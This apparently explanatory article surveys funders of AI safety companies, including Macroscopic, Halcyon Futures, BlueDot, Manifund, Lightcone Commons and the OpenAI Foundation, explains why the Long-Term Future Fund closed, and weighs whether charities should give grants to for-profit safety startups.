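Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit formerly called Polaris Ventures, makes grants and also invests in companies. Its AI work covers misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. Manifund reports that Macroscopic plans to give up to $100 million in 2026 across all its causes, in grants of $100,000 to $15 million. Companies can send a proposal by email, but Macroscopic finds most of its grantees itself and doesn't answer most of the proposals it gets.

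The EA Forum page *Macroscopic Ventures* lists Anthropic's first two large funding rounds among the nonprofit's past investments. A charity can therefore end up owning part of a leading AI developer without any billionaire donating the shares. Neither description of the nonprofit gives the size of the stake, which would matter a great deal to anyone judging Macroscopic's independence.

Halcyon Futures helps people start organizations in AI safety, cybersecurity and biosecurity. It divides its support by type of recipient, according to Manifund:

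- People changing careers can get grants of up to $500,000.
- New nonprofits can get grants of up to $3 million.
- Companies can get venture investments of up to $5 million, "and sometimes much more."

Halcyon says it has helped launch 30 organizations and companies, which have since raised $500 million. That total doesn't show how much they would have raised without Halcyon, or how much of it went to safety work.

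The Delphi Podcast's notes for an episode with Halcyon's Mike McCormick describe Halcyon's model as "nonprofit first, fund second." The notes present Goodfire, an interpretability company, as an example of how career grants can lead people into that research. A career grant can help a future founder before there is a company to invest in or a shareholder to benefit. A donor-advised fund couldn't make such a grant directly, though, because the recipient is an individual.

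The example company could ask Halcyon for the whole $2 million, since Halcyon makes investments that large. But Halcyon is an investor, so the company would have to persuade it that the business as a whole was promising.

### BlueDot, Manifund and Lightcone Commons

BlueDot Impact began as a training organization and started making grants on a large scale in 2026. Its seed grants pay $20,000 to $200,000 over six to 12 months to help start a project or organization in AI safety or biosecurity. Decisions usually take about four weeks, according to Manifund. BlueDot can fund companies "in some cases," but it has not published the number of seed grants or their total value, so outsiders can't tell how often it does.

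Founders can also spend five days at BlueDot's Incubator Week and pitch for up to $200,000. In October 2026, BlueDot announced Fulcrum, a program with Entrepreneurs First, which invests in new founders. Participants may receive a grant from BlueDot or an investment from Entrepreneurs First, so the program can decide which to offer after seeing what they want to build.

Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot $25.6 million in general support over three years. This makes BlueDot an example of a charity that can choose small startups for a much larger funder.

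Manifund lets anyone post a public proposal and ask for up to $500,000. It also gives budgets to "regrantors," experts who choose which projects to fund. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 of their grants from April 2025 to June 2026, worth about $2 million in total and under $14,000 on average. The list includes project names but not the recipients' legal form, so it can't be used for a count like the one for SFF. For example, Lyptus Research received $150,000, but its entry describes it only as an early-stage research group in Sydney.

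Lightcone Commons, a platform that started in July 2026, uses a method similar to SFF's to combine several donors' money. It expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* notes that companies, individuals and politically active nonprofits can receive grants through the platform. Lightcone Commons had not published its results by November 1, but the prediction market company Manifold Markets had announced a $275,000 grant, according to Manifund.

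Businesses sometimes fund safety companies too. Mercor committed $5 million to safety research in September 2026, and public benefit corporations and small startups in the US or UK can apply. Mercor excludes startups that sell AI training data, presumably because they would compete with it.

### Astera and the OpenAI Foundation

Astera mainly supports one AI safety group, Simplex. Simplex is also due to receive $647,000 in SFF's 2026 round through Epistea, a Czech nonprofit association. These records don't show that either funder's support for Simplex goes to a for-profit company.

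The OpenAI Foundation could become one of the largest funders of safety companies, but it has disclosed little about its AI safety grants. In June 2026 it said it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience," which includes the safety of AI models and defenses against biological and cyber threats. By November it had not named the recipients or opened a way to apply. Manifund cites a report by Inside Philanthropy that the foundation had paid out nearly $200 million across all its programs by late September.

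A company that competes with OpenAI, or tests its models, would have a particular reason to want those names. The foundation's wealth is largely in OpenAI shares, so its grants raise the same questions about independence as grants from a large Anthropic shareholder.

The table summarizes these records. "Not published" means the funder has not released the information, and "not given" means the sources described above do not include it.

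| Funder | How a company can apply | What it can receive | Amount | Named companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Open application | Grant or investment | Grants of $27,000 to $598,000 in 2026; investments not given | Seven in 2026, including TamperSec and Apollo |
| Jaan Tallinn, personally | Not given | Investment | Over $100 million in total by 2023 | Anthropic, DeepMind |
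| Macroscopic | Email, usually without a reply | Investment; grants to companies not given | Investments not given | Anthropic |
| Halcyon Futures | Email | Investment | Up to $5 million, sometimes much more | Goodfire, in connection with career grants |
| BlueDot Impact | Open application | Grant, in some cases | $20,000 to $200,000 | Not given |
| Manifund | Public proposal | Grant | Up to $500,000 | Legal form of recipients not given |
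| Lightcone Commons | Open application | Grant | $275,000 in the one known case | Manifold Markets |
| Astera | Not given | Not given | Not given | Simplex, legal form not given |
| OpenAI Foundation | No application route | Not published | Not published by recipient | Not published |

A company looking for $2 million to fund public research has few options. Most open applications lead to grants of a few hundred thousand dollars at most, and the funders that can pay a company millions mainly do so in exchange for shares.

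### Why the Long-Term Future Fund closed

For nine years, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was one of the main places to apply for a small grant in AI safety. It was part of EA Funds, a grantmaking program at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). According to EA Funds, the LTFF made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000 each.

In August 2026, the Long-Term Future Fund's managers announced that they were closing it. One manager wrote that most of the fund's grants fit comfortably within what CEA could do, but that many of the grants they were most excited about were legally complex or risky for CEA's reputation. These included grants to individuals, to for-profit companies, and for work close to policy or nonpartisan advocacy.

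These grants took up a disproportionate amount of time, and eventually the manager began to consider only grants that CEA could handle. Grant databases don't show this kind of caution, because a grant that nobody seriously considers leaves no record.

The post doesn't say how many of the difficult grants involved companies, so it is unclear how much of the trouble they caused. It also gives other reasons for closing. Many more funders support AI safety now than in 2017, and the managers had other projects they thought were more valuable. The author also doubted that full-time grantmaking was a good way to develop deep knowledge of the field. The fund had already shrunk. According to Manifund, it gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025.

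The author called CEA's caution reasonable but did not want to keep working under it. EA Funds has replaced LTFF with the Transformative AI Fund, which can still make the difficult kinds of grants, and CEA is trying to make those grants easier to process.

LTFF had about $3.7 million left. Its managers are sending roughly $900,000 to the new fund and most of the remaining $2.8 million through Lightcone Commons, a platform that can readily fund companies, so they have not given up on such grants.

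### How much of the problem is legal?

Nobody has measured how much more money safety companies would receive if the law were simpler. But funders' records make some explanations of what holds them back more plausible than others.

A legal ban can't be what holds funders back, because funders already make grants to for-profit companies. BlueDot and LTFF both operated in the nonprofit sector and considered companies eligible. Limits on what a charity's grant can pay for make these grants less useful to companies but don't prevent them.

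The cost of compliance is a better explanation, especially for small grants. If a funder spent $5,000 on legal work and monitoring for each grant to a company, that would be 12% of an average LTFF grant but only 0.25% of the example foundation's $2 million. Coefficient Giving also cited logistics when it said that restricted grants to companies would be rare in one of its calls for proposals.

But SFF's record suggests that easier compliance would not be enough. Tallinn can pay companies through SFC without following the foundation rules, yet only about 2.6% of his money in the 2026 main round is going to them, compared with 3.3% for Moskovitz. If paperwork were the main obstacle, Tallinn would probably give companies more, since he has removed most of it.

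An important weakness of this comparison is that SFF hasn't published how many companies applied. Companies won 6% of the grants, but if they also submitted 6% of the applications, they did about as well as everyone else. The open-source requirement may also discourage companies that want to sell what they develop, and SFC's own checks can still take months. A funder could provide much better evidence by reporting how many companies apply, how many succeed and why it rejects the others.

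Another explanation is that funders expect investors to pay for anything that could earn a profit. This is consistent with how the largest sums reach companies. Halcyon offers grants to nonprofits and investments to companies, and Tallinn's startup investments are much larger than his recent grants to companies. Coefficient also expects to support companies by buying shares. Counting only grants therefore understates how much money safety companies receive.

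Leaving companies to investors also makes sense for products that customers will buy. But a funder that does this with every company will miss public research that customers have little reason to pay for, even when a company employs the best people to do it.

Fear of making AI more dangerous probably affects the total less, although it clearly influences some donors. Tallinn has said he is unsure whether Anthropic, or anyone, should be building such powerful models. Manifund lists legal limits on AI development and ways to switch it off among his current priorities for SFF. But his regrets concern companies that train frontier models, and those regrets give him little reason to reject a company that makes tamper-evident hardware. SFF's largest company grant in 2026 went to TamperSec, which works on hardware security.

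Simpler rules would probably help most with grants of less than about $200,000, where a few thousand dollars of legal work can determine whether a project is worth funding. They would help much less with a $10 million funding round, which depends mainly on whether a donor thinks the company deserves charitable money.

### Should charity fund safety companies?

People who start safety companies often argue that a product can get safety methods into use where research alone can't. A paper on detecting deception by AI models helps only if somebody reads it and builds something from it. A company can add the method to software that banks and hospitals already use, learn where it fails and send every customer a correction. Governments may also find it easier to require a safety measure if businesses can already buy one.

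Supporters also argue that nonprofits have bad incentives. A research group can spend years on an unproductive idea if it keeps persuading grantmakers, whereas a company whose product doesn't work should eventually lose its customers. This is a fair criticism of nonprofits, but sales are a poor measure of some kinds of safety. A customer will notice if software misses errors in its invoices, but may not notice, or care, whether the software reduces a small risk of a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people.

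The case for early grants is stronger. EA Funds argues that AI safety may soon have more money than organizations able to use it. Founders often must choose between a secure job and months of uncertain fundraising, and a first grant of $25,000 can determine whether a pilot project happens. This argument is about new organizations in general, but it applies to companies too. A small grant could pay for a public test of an idea before investors will consider it.

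EA Funds also expects most such grants to achieve little, with a few large successes making up for the rest. If the grantee is a company, its founders and later investors would own much of the financial gain from those successes. A charity can accept that if the public gets the research, but less easily if the grant only makes the startup more valuable.

Critics worry most that a safety company will change once it has investors to satisfy. Their main example is Anthropic, which began with a focus on safety and became one of the leading developers of the technology it warned about. Its defenders can reply that a frontier lab that takes safety seriously is better than one that doesn't. Early funders such as Tallinn and Macroscopic could not know how the company would turn out, and their small stakes gave them little control over its direction.

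Most safety startups are unlike Anthropic, however. A company that sells monitoring software could abandon its research or start building more capable AI agents, but it is unlikely to raise the billions of dollars needed to train a frontier model. The more common risk is that it will stop publishing, or soften its findings to please the AI developers who buy its services. An evaluator that earns most of its income from two labs has a reason not to embarrass either. Charitable funding could make the evaluator more independent, provided it pays for tests that the labs don't control.

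Another objection is that safety tools can speed up the use of AI. If monitoring software makes agents reliable enough for a bank to use, the bank may deploy thousands of them. Some critics welcome the unreliability of current systems because it slows deployment. This is a serious objection to some research, but it applies to nonprofits too. A nonprofit that published the same method for free might speed up deployment even more.

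Secrecy is a more specific problem, because companies have a commercial reason to hide their best ideas. Founders sometimes answer that secret research is better than none, which is true only if the research wouldn't have happened without the company. If the company hires researchers away from a university lab where they would have published everything, the public loses. SFF's open-source requirement is a sensible response, because a company that accepts it gives up some of the advantage that would otherwise make the grant a private benefit.

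The strongest candidates for charitable grants are therefore companies with unusual skills or access that agree to publish work their customers won't pay for. The example company's interpretability study fits that description, but its monitoring software generally doesn't. A donor who wants to support the software should invest instead, and should be able to explain why other investors haven't already.
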